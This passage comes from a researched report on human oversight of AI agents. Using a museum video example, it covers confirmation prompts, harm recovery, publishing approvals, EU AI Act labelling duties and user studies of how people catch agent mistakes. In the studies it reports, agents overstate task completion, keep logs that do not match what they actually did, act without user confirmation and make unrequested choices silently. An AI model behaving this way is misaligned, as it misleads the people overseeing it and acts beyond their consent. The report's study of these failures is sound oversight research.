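The size of the gap partly reflects how the researchers built the tests. All 328 cases were risky, so a model that called everything risky would score 100% on knowledge and identification. The execution tests came from situations where agents had already gone wrong, so agents would do better on randomly selected tasks. The finding that a model may perform an action it would call dangerous if asked is still convincing, because even a model that is too quick to call things risky should hesitate before acting.

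The last column supports using a separate judge, as Magentic-UI does. The checker uses the same model as the agent but only looks for risky actions that the user hasn't confirmed. It summarises the situation in general terms before deciding. In one example, a checker without this summary flagged the date range of some financial data. With the summary, it flagged the more basic problem that the agent was about to send sensitive data without the user's consent.

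Across the eight models tested with the checker, the average pass rate rose from 14% to 69%, and the agents remained about as helpful as they were with safety instructions alone, but they still failed about three times in ten. A checker based on the same model may also miss the same problems as the agent. If the agent overlooks that a photograph needs permission, a second copy of it probably will too.

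These models date from 2023 to early 2025, and developers have since trained agents specifically to ask. OpenAI has published several measurements of this in its system cards, the documents in which it reports tests of its models. Its early browsing agent, Operator, already had confirmation prompts before critical actions. In July 2025, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gave figures for an agent trained to ask before it finalises anything that affects the outside world, such as a purchase or an email. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has results for four later models. The table shows how often each one asked when it should have:

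| Model | Consequential actions in general | High-stakes messages | Financial transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | 91.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 91% | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94% | 98% | 100% |

These results are much better than those of Tang and colleagues, though the tests are different and OpenAI was measuring its own products. The general rate has barely changed since 2025. OpenAI considered the 91.0% an underestimate because many apparent failures came from flaws in the test. The tests may also have changed between the two cards, so small differences between the first row and the rest don't mean much.

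Neither card has a separate figure for publishing. If posting the museum's video counts as a high-stakes message, GPT-5.5 would fail to ask for confirmation about 2% of the time, or roughly seven times a year for a museum that posts daily. If it counts only as a general action, the rate would be 6%, or about 22 times a year. A fixed rule in the software would catch these cases if the software recognises the action as publishing. In ChatGPT agent, OpenAI added restrictions that don't depend on the model's judgement. At launch, programs the agent ran could download images and certain datasets but not send anything out, so the agent could not use them to bypass the confirmation prompt.

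The figures also measure only missed requests, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%. OpenAI also tests for unnecessary confirmation requests. It lists them among deceptive behaviours in the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking because its earlier research had found them in GPT-5.1 Thinking. A useful measure for designers would combine both errors, since approval fatigue from many unnecessary requests makes the necessary ones less effective.

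Developers who build on GPT-5.5 can write their own policy for when the model should ask for confirmation, while OpenAI sets the policy for high-risk actions. A company that sells video agents to museums could require confirmation before every public post and let the agent save drafts without asking. OpenAI doesn't report how reliably the model follows such custom policies.

When ChatGPT agent was working somewhere sensitive, such as an email or bank account, it also paused if the user became inactive or left the conversation. That would help when the press officer goes to lunch, but it might not catch someone who keeps the window open without watching it.

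### Acting first and repairing afterwards

Instead of asking first, the agent can act and then repair any damage, so the press officer would lose time only when something went wrong. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, call this repair "harm recovery", meaning returning the computer from a harmful state to a safe one in a way that people would approve of.

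An agent can usually repair damage in several ways. If it has installed malicious software, it could disconnect the computer, remove the program, restore a backup or erase the disk and start again. To find out what people value in a repair, Li and colleagues collected 1,130 comparisons between pairs of written repair plans. People tended to prefer quick, narrowly targeted repairs to thorough ones. But when two people judged the same pair, they agreed only slightly more often than chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). An agent that chooses the most popular repair may therefore often choose one that its own user doesn't want.

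The researchers then built BackBench, a set of 50 tasks that each begin after an agent has caused harm on a Linux computer. In one, the agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee data in a public chat channel instead of the accounting team's private one. The agent then deletes the message, checks who still has access, shares the file in the right channel and tells the people concerned.

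The study compared three versions of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One worked without extra help. The other two wrote 10 possible repair plans and chose one, using either a written list of what people value or a small model trained on the 1,130 comparisons. Human judges preferred the version with the trained model to the unaided agent 67% of the time, and the version with the list 61% of the time, according to a statistical model fitted to their choices.

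These percentages show which repair people preferred, not how much harm it undid. Both repairs in a pair could be good, or both could leave most of the damage in place. BackBench also covers only harm that someone or something has already detected. An agent that posts the wrong opening date, believing it is right, has no reason to begin a repair.

Undoing changes can be difficult even when all the damage is on one computer. OpenAI tested whether agents could reverse their own changes to files after long runs without disturbing the user's work. GPT-5.5 did this perfectly in 52% of cases, compared with 18% for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

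Some harm can't be undone, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Deleting the message with the employee data doesn't make colleagues forget what they have read. The judges in these experiments were not the people whose data the agent had exposed, and those people might well prefer a thorough repair to a quick one. Li and colleagues present repair as an addition to prevention, not a substitute, and warn that its availability could weaken the incentive to prevent harm.

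A small change to the earlier rule for review shows when acting first makes sense. Asking first pays on average if

*e* × *n* × [*r* + (1 − *q*) × *L*] > *c*

where *r* is the cost of the repair, *q* is the share of the loss *L* that it undoes, and the other letters mean the same as before.

With the museum's invented figures (*e* = 2%, *n* = 60%, *c* = $0.50 and *L* = $500) and a $5 repair, acting first is cheaper only if the repair undoes more than about 93% of the loss. A repair could plausibly do that when the agent has put a picture in the wrong place on the editing timeline, where the loss is also far smaller than $500, but it is unlikely to do so for a public post with the wrong opening date.

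## Approval before publication in practice and in law

A public post is hard to repair, so the museum's last good chance to catch a mistake comes just before release. By then the press officer may have accepted the specification, commented on a rough cut and written "looks good" under a draft. Someone who approves a draft means that the work is going in the right direction and usually expects to see it again, so an agent misunderstands the press officer if it treats "looks good" as permission to post.

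### What the approval should cover

Before she consents to publication, the press officer needs to know:

- **The exact item:** the final video with its sound, caption, thumbnail and any label.
- **Its sources:** where each fact and picture came from, and whether the museum may use it.
- **The account:** the museum's, the council's or her own.
- **The audience:** the public, a mailing list or only the museum's staff.
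- **The time of release:** a video that announces "we open tomorrow" is correct on only one day.

Software can tie her approval to these details. When she approves the video, the system calculates a hash, a short string of characters computed from the file's contents, and stores it with the caption, account, audience and release time. Changing a single frame would change the hash. Just before posting, the publishing program recalculates the hash and compares it and the other details with the stored record. If anything differs, it cancels the approval and asks her again. Like Magentic-UI's guard, this check should be part of the program rather than an instruction to the agent.

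Any edit the agent makes after approval should cancel that approval, even a moved comma, because a program can't reliably tell which changes matter. Swapping two digits, for example, turns 1874 into 1847. A better way to save time than exempting small edits is to make the second approval quick, for example by playing only the seconds that changed and a little on either side.

A matching hash doesn't guarantee that the public will see what she approved. The platform may crop the video or choose its own thumbnail, so she would need to check a private upload. The approved video can also become wrong without changing, for example if the museum postpones the opening after she has scheduled the post. An approval should therefore expire after a set time, or when one of the sources changes.

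### A publishing pipeline with two approvals

Hernandez and colleagues built a system for software guides that is one of the few documented cases of an agent that published regularly under human approval. The agent needs approval twice, first for an outline of four to seven sections and then for the bundle it writes from that outline: a main page, subpages, social media posts and message templates.

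Between the two approvals, the agent's writing has to pass four layers of automatic checks:

1. The agent reads example guides of the same type and matches their depth and tone.
2. It may not include unverified web addresses, outdated prices or invented features.
3. A style filter looks for 24 common faults of machine-written prose.
4. The agent works through a checklist for each item, with four points for a guide, eight for a post and four for a message.

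A further nine-point checklist for the whole run follows before the bundle reaches the operator, who can approve it or send it back.

The agent that writes the guide also runs these checks, since the system has no separate reviewing agent. This keeps the system simple, but the agent may overlook its own mistakes.

The second approval may also not cover the images. The paper lists only text in the bundle. A separate program generates the cover image and attaches it at the publication stage, and the published guide also has screenshots and a branded graphic. The paper doesn't make the order entirely clear, but if the operator approves the bundle before these images exist, nobody has approved exactly what readers see. A museum that copied this design should put the second approval after the last image is added.

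Changes to the agent's rules don't need approval in advance. Twice a week, an automatic analysis of readers' reactions updates a file of rules for later guides, and the new rules take effect unless the operator overrides them. For example, posts with a contrarian opening scored 1.83 times the baseline in the first analysis, so that style became the default. A rule that favours provocative openings could give the operator more to correct at the second approval.

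#### What the results show

Between March and July 2026, the system published 26 documented guides. The operator reported taking three guides a week from topic to scheduled post in about 1.5 hours, or 30 minutes each. But 26 guides in five months is about 1.2 a week, so if the operator spent 1.5 hours every week, each documented guide took about 75 minutes. Including the roughly 15 guides that the team scheduled but never registered would lower this to about 48 minutes.

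A later product built on the same core kept both approvals but left out distributing the guides. In six runs, each guide took about 10 minutes of the operator's time and cost an average of $1.35 for the AI model and source retrieval. At $30 an hour, the operator's time would cost $5 per guide, more than the model and retrieval. The people running the systems estimated both figures for operator time.

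This account shows that one team could sustain a two-approval process for months with tolerable effort. It doesn't show how effective either approval was, because Hernandez and colleagues don't report how many outlines or bundles the operator rejected, which errors the operator corrected, or how many errors readers found afterwards. They also say they didn't measure factual error rates. The agent is instructed to remember recurring problems from human review, so the team may have some of this information. The published results are mostly about engagement, such as the 3,014 comments from readers asking for a guide, which doesn't show whether the guides were accurate.

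Even if a single team counted corrections, its results would depend on its operator and subject. This operator knew the software tools and could check a written command against official documentation, which is faster than the work of a press officer who has to judge forty videos.

### The cost of inspection

Suppose the museum asks its agent for 40 clips of 45 seconds, one for each object in the exhibition. Watching every clip once takes 30 minutes. If the press officer also spends 15 seconds checking each clip's caption and destination, and rewatches eight clips after corrections, the total rises to 46 minutes.

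For a larger batch, she might prefer to watch a random sample. If 2 of 100 clips are defective and she picks 10, the probability that she misses both is

(90/100) × (89/99) ≈ 81%.

The sample therefore contains at least one defective clip only about 19% of the time. She would have to watch 30 clips for a roughly even chance of seeing one, and 69 for a 90% chance. These figures hold only if she recognises every defect she sees. If she notices only 60% of defects, as in the earlier examples, she finds a problem in a sample of 10 about 12% of the time.

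Sampling is much better at finding a fault that affects many clips. If the agent put last spring's dates in 30 of the 100 clips, a sample of 10 would include at least one of them about 98% of the time, and she could then hold back the whole batch.

Automatic screening checks every clip and sends the reviewer only those it flags. The table compares the options for 100 clips, two of them defective. It uses invented rates and assumes that the reviewer notices 60% of the defects in the clips she checks, and that the screening program flags 80% of defective clips and 5% of sound ones.

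| Method | Viewing time | Defective clips caught on average |
|---|---|---|
| Watch everything | 75 minutes | 1.2 |
| Watch a random 10 | 7.5 minutes | 0.12 |
| Screen everything, watch what is flagged | About 5 minutes | About 1 |
| Delay the release by a day | None | None, unless somebody looks |

Random sampling takes about an hour of viewing for each defect caught, the same as full review, so it saves time only by catching fewer defects. Screening is far more efficient here, but only because the program detects most of the defects. If it works from transcripts, it could pass every clip in which the voice says "Stratchan". To guard against this, the press officer could watch the flagged clips and a few random ones that the program passed.

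A delay before publication gives other people time to object. The curator could look through the queue, or the museum could send the photographer the clip that uses his picture. Cancelling a queued post is much easier than repairing the harm from a published one. But a delay doesn't help if everyone assumes that somebody else is checking, and it's unsuitable for urgent news, such as a closure that afternoon.

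These savings hardly matter for a single 60-second video, so the press officer should just watch it. With a large batch, she could watch every clip that makes claims about living people or uses someone else's pictures, and rely on screening and a sample for the rest.

### Which published work needs a label in the EU

The EU's AI Act treats some reviewed publications differently from unreviewed ones. Paragraph 4 of Article 50, which appears in full on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, sets out two duties for deployers, meaning organisations or people who use an AI system for professional purposes:

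- **Images, audio and video:** if the content is a deepfake, the deployer must disclose that AI generated or manipulated it.
- **Text:** if the deployer publishes the text to inform the public on matters of public interest, it must disclose that AI generated or manipulated it. This duty doesn't apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for its publication.

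The exception for reviewed work applies only to text. Deepfakes are exempt from disclosure when the law authorises their use for dealing with crime, and those in evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works need a lighter form of disclosure. The museum still has to label a deepfake image, recording or video even if the press officer has reviewed it carefully.

Treating text and pictures differently makes some sense. An editor who checks a text can take responsibility for whether it's true, but a generated picture still isn't a photograph after an editor has checked it.

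#### How much counts as a deepfake

The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret "existing" broadly, to include things that could plausibly exist or have existed. Content can be a deepfake even if the deployer doesn't intend to deceive anyone. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

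On this reading, a realistic picture of a loom that the mill never owned could be a deepfake, especially in a video that viewers take as factual. The museum probably couldn't rely on the lighter rule for creative works, because the European Commission considers that the informative purpose prevails when a work is both informative and creative.

Here is how the rules might apply to the museum, though each case would depend on its details:

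| Item | Does it need a label? | Does human review change this? |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic generated picture of a loom | Probably | No |
| Clone of the curator's voice reading the narration | Probably | No |
| 1931 photograph with the noise removed | Probably not | No |
| AI-written caption that only advertises the exhibition | Probably not | No |
| AI-written article on the council's plan to demolish the mill | Yes, unless the exception applies | Yes, if someone also holds editorial responsibility |

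The press officer's generic synthetic narrator is harder to classify than a cloned voice. The guidelines count realistic artificial personas as "persons" but exclude voices for fictional characters if nobody is deceived about who is speaking, so a cautious museum would label the narration.

The museum is the deployer because the press officer works under its instructions. A platform that only hosts the video is not a deployer. A museum outside the EU may also have to comply, because the European Commission treats anyone who posts a deepfake on the globally accessible internet as foreseeing its use in the EU.

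Viewers must be able to perceive the label without special tools, no later than when they first encounter the content, so an invisible mark that the video generator embeds in the file is not enough. The museum can use a platform's own labelling tool if it produces a clear label. If the agent adds the label to the video file, it should do so before the press officer's final review, so that the officer approves the same file the agent publishes.

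#### What counts as reviewing a text

Article 50 doesn't define human review, but the European Commission's standard requires people with relevant knowledge to deliberately examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check its facts. A spelling check, an automated review or a quick approval by an editor who hasn't engaged with the content doesn't qualify. For example, the exception wouldn't cover an article that a second AI system has edited and a person has checked only for grammar.

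Any substantive change by an AI system after the review cancels the exception. If the press officer approves the article about the demolition and the agent then rewrites two paragraphs, the museum has to label it or review it again. This resembles the rule that a changed file needs a new approval, although the law is less strict about trivial changes.

Somebody must also hold ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The European Commission expects the name and contact details of that person, role or organisation to be easy for the public to find, for instance in a website's legal notice.

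Readers can't tell from the label how carefully anyone reviewed the work. The museum can correctly label a video that none of its staff have watched. An unlabelled article may have had a careful editor, may fall outside the rule, or may break it. Article 50 doesn't require the publisher to tell readers what the reviewer checked. It also gives publishers a reason to review texts, since they can then omit the label, but no similar reason to review deepfakes.

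### The legal position in December 2026

The duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed some other duties and added new prohibitions:

| Rule | Who must comply | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of deepfakes and certain texts, Article 50(4) | Deployers | Applies |
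| Machine-readable marks in AI output, Article 50(2) | Providers of AI systems | Applies, with a grace period until 2 December for systems on the market before 2 August |
| Ban on AI for sexual images of children and intimate images without consent, Article 5 | Providers and deployers | Applies from 2 December |
| Human oversight of high-risk systems, Article 14 | Mainly providers | Does not apply yet |

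The museum doesn't have to go back and label deepfakes that it made before 2 August. For texts, the requirement depends on the date of publication, so if the agent writes an article on a matter of public interest in July and the museum publishes it unreviewed in December, the article needs a label.

The new ban is relevant to cases like Grok's altered photographs, where the requester would have approved the result. It covers systems meant to make such images. It also covers systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them, if the provider hasn't put reasonable safeguards in place. The provider's duty therefore doesn't depend on the requester's judgement.

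A voluntary code of practice helps organisations comply with the rules on marking and labelling. Independent experts drew it up, and the Commission published it on 10 June (Munch, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). The Commission found the code adequate on 8 July, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board endorsed that assessment the next day (*Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). For video, the code requires signatories to show a label at the start and, where possible, at regular intervals, which helps viewers who join late or see only an extract. Organisations that don't sign must still comply with Article 50 and show in some other way that they do.

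Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the limit is the lower of the two. If the museum counted as such an enterprise and had a turnover of €400,000, the maximum would be €12,000.

#### Human oversight under Article 14

Article 14 covers human oversight, but only for AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, such a system must allow the people overseeing it to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, stop it safely, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces.

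Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must confirm it separately. The law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum work if it would be disproportionate.

Under the July amendments, Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometric identification. It applies from 2 August 2028 to AI systems that are high-risk because of their role in products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. A museum's video agent would normally not belong to either group, so Article 14 wouldn't require anyone to oversee it even after those dates.

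## Experiments on how people check agents

A review prevents harm only if the reviewer notices what is wrong. The earlier calculations used a made-up figure of 60% for the share of serious errors the press officer noticed. Experiments provide real figures, though mostly for other kinds of work, such as computer code and online shopping. Some experiments also measure how much people like a way of checking or how quickly they finish, and both can improve without people noticing more errors.

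### How people look for an agent's mistakes

Before building their time model, Zhou and colleagues watched eight people use three publicly available agents: Manus, ChatGPT agent and Browser Use. Each person did five tasks, for 40 trials in all. They checked every step of the first task and only the end result of the other four.

In one media task, the agent had to turn a photograph into a Coca-Cola advertisement by clearing a table, swapping a Sprite for a Coke, removing a man and moving the scene outdoors. It often selected the wrong parts of the picture or applied the wrong filter, and the result was far from what was requested.

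The most common error across the tasks was a mismatch between the agent's log and its actions. In a travel booking, for example, the log listed a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July selected. Someone who read only the log would have missed the wrong date. If the log lists "photo credit added", the museum's press officer should therefore check that the credit appears in the video.

In 35 of the 40 trials, participants looked for the source of a problem, and in 33 they had the agent correct it. Two participants who knew the cooking game Overcooked well skipped the usual step-by-step search and went straight to the relevant moments. Participants missed errors in only five trials, all involving hotel bookings or Overcooked, but some of those errors were glaring.

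Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. A stop button didn't solve the problem for six of them, who still didn't know when to look.

### Several checks against one check at the end

Zhou and colleagues then ran an experiment with 48 people from a university community, comparing a single check at the end with checks at the moments their model had calculated. The agents were simulated. Participants saw a loading screen and then prepared screenshots, so every run took a fixed time and any error was in a known place.

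Each participant did three kinds of task (shopping, image editing and Overcooked) under both arrangements. The error was at the same point in both runs of a pair, but the content differed. A seventh run had no error, so participants wouldn't learn to expect one every time. The image-editing error copied a real agent failure in which a badly placed selection left an unwanted object in the picture. Participants who spotted a problem clicked back through the steps and marked the first bad one, and the agent repeated everything from there.

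The extra checks reduced the average time per task from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or by 13.54%. The saving was much smaller for image editing:

| Task | Steps | Time to repeat one step | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 20 seconds | 47.6 seconds (17.44%) |
| Image editing | 12 | 10 seconds | 17.4 seconds (7.46%) |
| Overcooked | 16 | 10 seconds | 49.0 seconds (15.64%) |

Run length probably explains part of this difference. Repeating a whole run takes 160 seconds for shopping and Overcooked but only 120 for image editing, so finding an error late wastes less time there. Shopping also had no errors in the middle of the run, where extra checks were of little use.

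Extra checks reduced the time taken by about 29% when the error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

Suppose the image editor stops for a check after every four of its 12 steps. If step 2 is wrong, the user finds out after step 4 and the agent repeats three steps. With a single check at the end, it would repeat 11. If step 12 is wrong, the agent repeats one step under either arrangement, and the user has spent time on two earlier checks without finding an error. For the museum, this favours checking the script and the choice of exhibition early, since everything else depends on them.

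#### Whose time the checks saved

Most of the time saved was time spent waiting for the agent, whose running time made up about 78% of the total. With extra checks, redo time fell by 22% and the time spent locating errors fell by 17%. If the 22% applies to all of the agent's running time, which fits the totals best, the two reductions come to about 52 seconds. But the total fell by only 36 seconds, so participants would have spent about 16 seconds more on confirmations. Their own work would have increased by about 12 seconds per task, even though each confirmation took 38% less time than before.

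That is still worthwhile for someone who has to wait for the result, but perhaps not for someone who can do other work in the meantime.

Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the extra checks, seven preferred a single check at the end and two had no preference. Most (77%) disagreed that the checks disrupted their work, and 83% agreed that the checks helped prevent harmful errors. The latter can only be an impression, because nothing in the simulation could harm anyone.

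#### What the simulation leaves untested

The overall comparison covers 144 pairs of runs, three per participant, so it seems to leave out the runs without an error. At the success rates the researchers assumed for each step, about a third of real runs would have no errors, and extra checks would only slow those down. Other runs would contain two or more errors, which might make early checks more valuable. The average saving in practice could therefore be higher or lower than 13.54%.

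The model also had the unusual advantage of known error rates. Zhou and colleagues set the success rate per step at 87.5% for shopping, 91% for image editing and 93% for Overcooked, and calculated the schedules from these numbers. They estimated checking times in a pilot study and adjusted them every five to ten participants. A museum with a new video agent would have to guess both the success rate and the checking times. If the agent were much more reliable than the museum thought, the schedule would contain too many checks.

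It is also unclear how much the exact schedule matters. Participants compared the schedule only with a single check at the end, not with evenly spaced checks. In a computer simulation, Zhou and colleagues found that placing checks at random, with the best number of checks, was only slightly slower than their schedule. The experiment is better evidence for having a few checks than for calculating exactly where to put them, at least when every step is about equally risky.

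The results cover time and preference, but not how many errors people missed under each arrangement. Sessions lasted about 15 minutes, too short to show the approval fatigue that can build up over weeks of routine work. Whether an unwanted object remains in a picture is a matter of fact, so the experiment provides little evidence about matters of taste.

### Pausing at choices that belong to the user

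An agent can also do something valid that the user wouldn't have chosen. *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem with blind and low-vision people, who often can't see the options an agent passes over.

In the first part of one study, four people used a browsing agent for a week. The agent reported finishing 484 of the 576 feasible tasks, but only 189 of those were done correctly. It had plainly failed at 113. In the other 182, the request left something open and the agent settled it without asking. For example, when one user asked for the cheapest sparkling water, the agent picked one of several at the same price without mentioning the other flavours.

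When the researchers went through some of the tasks with the participants, they found that in 95% of the cases where the agent had failed to clarify a choice, the participants hadn't known there was a choice. Sighted people can be in the same position. If the museum's agent finds 50 photographs and shows the press officer only one, she can approve or reject it, but she can't know that she would have preferred another.

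Morae is a browsing agent that tries to detect such choices. At each step, it generates questions about whether the request is ambiguous and answers them from the web page. If it finds a real choice, it collects the details the user would need, pauses, and shows a short form with the options. It doesn't ask at the start, when it may not have found the options yet.

In a test on 256 tasks, half of which needed a pause, Morae paused at about 70% of the points where it should have, compared with 59% for OpenAI's Operator. About 40% of each agent's pauses were unnecessary or too early. On tasks that needed no pause, Morae completed 44.8%, compared with 55.5% for Operator.

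Ten blind or low-vision people then used Morae, Operator and TaxyAI, the open-source agent on which Morae is built. They worked on shopping, calendar and document tasks. The table gives the averages:

| | TaxyAI | Operator | Morae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 55.7 seconds | 86.6 seconds | 129.4 seconds |
| Tasks completed | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Choices that matched the user's preference | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

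All ten participants preferred Morae, although it took about 50% longer than Operator. If the times include failed attempts, the three agents took nearly the same time per completed task, with Morae about 6% slower than Operator.

The pauses may not explain all of Morae's advantage over Operator. Morae also played sounds for each action and worked with the users' own screen readers, while Operator streamed pictures of a remote browser that screen readers couldn't easily interpret. Morae's advantage might be smaller with sighted users. The researchers also took the tasks from the set they had used to test when Morae should pause, so users may have met more ambiguous requests than in ordinary use.

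### Approving plans and individual steps

A larger experiment, *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), tested whether involving people in an agent's planning, its actions or both improves the results. The 248 participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They worked with an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already an old model, on six simulated tasks such as exchanging currency and planning a trip. Every participant started with the same plans, three of which had faults.

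| What participants could do | Tasks carried out correctly |
|---|---|
| Neither edit the plan nor change actions | 54% |
| Approve or change each action | 53% |
| Edit the plan | 47% |
| Edit the plan and approve or change each action | 56% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but involvement in both stages increased participants' mental load on average.

The averages combine cases where involvement helped with cases where it hurt. The trip-planning task had a good plan, but the agent often selected an itinerary that didn't match the request. Participants who could intervene in each action caught some of these mistakes and raised the success rate from about 5% to about 22%. The alarm-clock task also had a good plan, but participants often made it worse when they edited it. Success fell from 95% to 75% among those who couldn't change the actions later.

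The currency task is the clearest test of whether people notice a bad plan. The task requested two transactions, but the plan put both into one step, and the agent could carry out only one action per step. The plan never worked without editing, yet between 80% and 89% of the participants who couldn't edit it said they trusted it to produce the correct outcome.

More than half still trusted the outcome after the agent had carried out only one of the two transactions. Approving each action didn't help them notice, as 56% of that group trusted the wrong result, compared with 52% of those who had no say. A person who approves actions one at a time is never asked about an action the agent fails to propose. The museum's agent might likewise ask permission to add the music, the captions and the title card, but leave out the photographer's credit without mentioning it.

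These trust figures need careful interpretation because the researchers counted trust in any imperfect plan as a mistake. One of the three imperfect plans, for a credit card payment, led to the correct result 78% of the time when nobody intervened, so trusting it was quite reasonable.

### Do reviewers notice errors?

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured error detection most directly. Thirty-six people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it failed an automatic test, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two, the code contained an error but passed the test. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

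Participants found and fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). The rate varied by task from 8% to 75%, so the average depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose.

Few of the failures came from not checking at all. The table shows how far participants got:

| Stage | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
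| Produced evidence of the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed the other two errors without going through all these stages.)

The biggest loss came between the first two stages. In 23 tasks, participants checked only in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to keep a running total of charges and refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

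Watching the museum's video from start to finish is a general check of this kind. It would probably catch a frozen picture but not the wrong year, because 1847 looks and sounds as plausible as 1874. To catch that error, the press officer has to realize the date could be wrong and check it in the catalogue. An approval screen could help by listing each factual claim next to its source, so that she doesn't have to decide what to check.

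People who caught a hidden error spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the errors and beginners fixed 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If the same is true of media, the curator would review the museum's script better than a colleague who uses agents every day but knows little about the mill.

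If reviewers detected 39% of errors, instead of the invented 60% in the earlier museum calculation, a $0.50 review at a 2% error rate would pay if an error costs more than about $64, up from $42. At a detection rate of 8%, as in the hardest programming task, the threshold rises to about $310. These figures are not estimates for video, but they show how much the case for a review depends on the kind of error.

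#### Confidence is a poor guide

Participants missed the error in 43 tasks, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence that the work met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. If the agent had asked "are you sure?", their answers would therefore have been of very little use for finding errors.

After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how well their solutions had done. Participants then fixed 51% of hidden errors, up from 28%, while their average confidence hardly changed. Practice could explain part of the improvement, but it seems worth telling reviewers what they have missed.

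A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came directly after a failed test, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure is based on only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive. If it holds up, reviewers who become more careful after seeing a bad video could lose that caution after a single good one.

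People can also trust an agent more when its work hasn't improved. In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that shows which facts the agent should change, which it must leave alone, and what the applications currently display. The 37 participants felt more able to recover from problems and trusted the agent more than they did with a chat interface, although the agent's recorded runs ended the same way in both. The interface may well be useful, but these ratings can't show whether people would catch more errors with it.

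#### When the website misleads both of them

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested whether people protect themselves better on manipulative websites when they supervise an agent than when they act alone. Each of 16 test sites had one trick, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data. The 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of the agent Operator doing the other eight. Letting the recording continue counted as approval, and skipping it counted as disagreement.

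According to the paper's text, supervision improved the results in 14 of the 16 tasks. Its own table shows an improvement in 10, no change in four and a decline in two. The agent also deserves much of the credit. When the researchers tested Operator without participants, it avoided the trick by itself on 11 of the sites. On the other five it stopped to ask the user, which makes those five the closest thing to a test of approval requests:

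| Trick | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful default setting | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Pressure to disclose information | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Hidden information | 20.0% | 33.3% |

On average, people avoided these five tricks 54% of the time when they supervised the agent and 33% when they worked alone. Each percentage in the table comes from only about 10 to 12 people, so the individual rows are unreliable. Even so, supervision probably helped, though many of the tricks still worked.

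People could avoid a trick without recognising it. Participants reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of the tasks where they supervised an agent, compared with 59% of those they did alone. They often stopped the agent because it had done something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. Reacting to unexpected behaviour protected them here, but it wouldn't help against a trick that leaves the agent's behaviour looking normal.

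Several participants also looked only at what the agent had selected. One didn't see the other products. Another went back to the website later, noticed that the trash bag the agent had chosen might be a smaller one, and would not have picked it. Something similar happened to the blind and low-vision people in the week-long trial that preceded Morae, but the participants here could have seen the alternatives on the screen.

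### What each experiment measured

The experiments differ so much in what they measured that nobody can rank the review points by combining their results.

| Experiment | Time | Correct results | Errors noticed | Media work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, main experiment | Yes | No | Not reported | Simulated image editing |
| Peng and colleagues | Yes | Yes, and matches with preferences | No | No |
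| *Plan-Then-Execute* | No | Yes | Indirectly, through trust | No |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* | No | Tricks avoided | Self-reported | No |

The last experiment comes closest to measuring prevented harm, but it used copies of websites and fictional personal data. No reviewer in the five experiments was protecting a real third party, such as the photographer whose picture appears in the museum's video.

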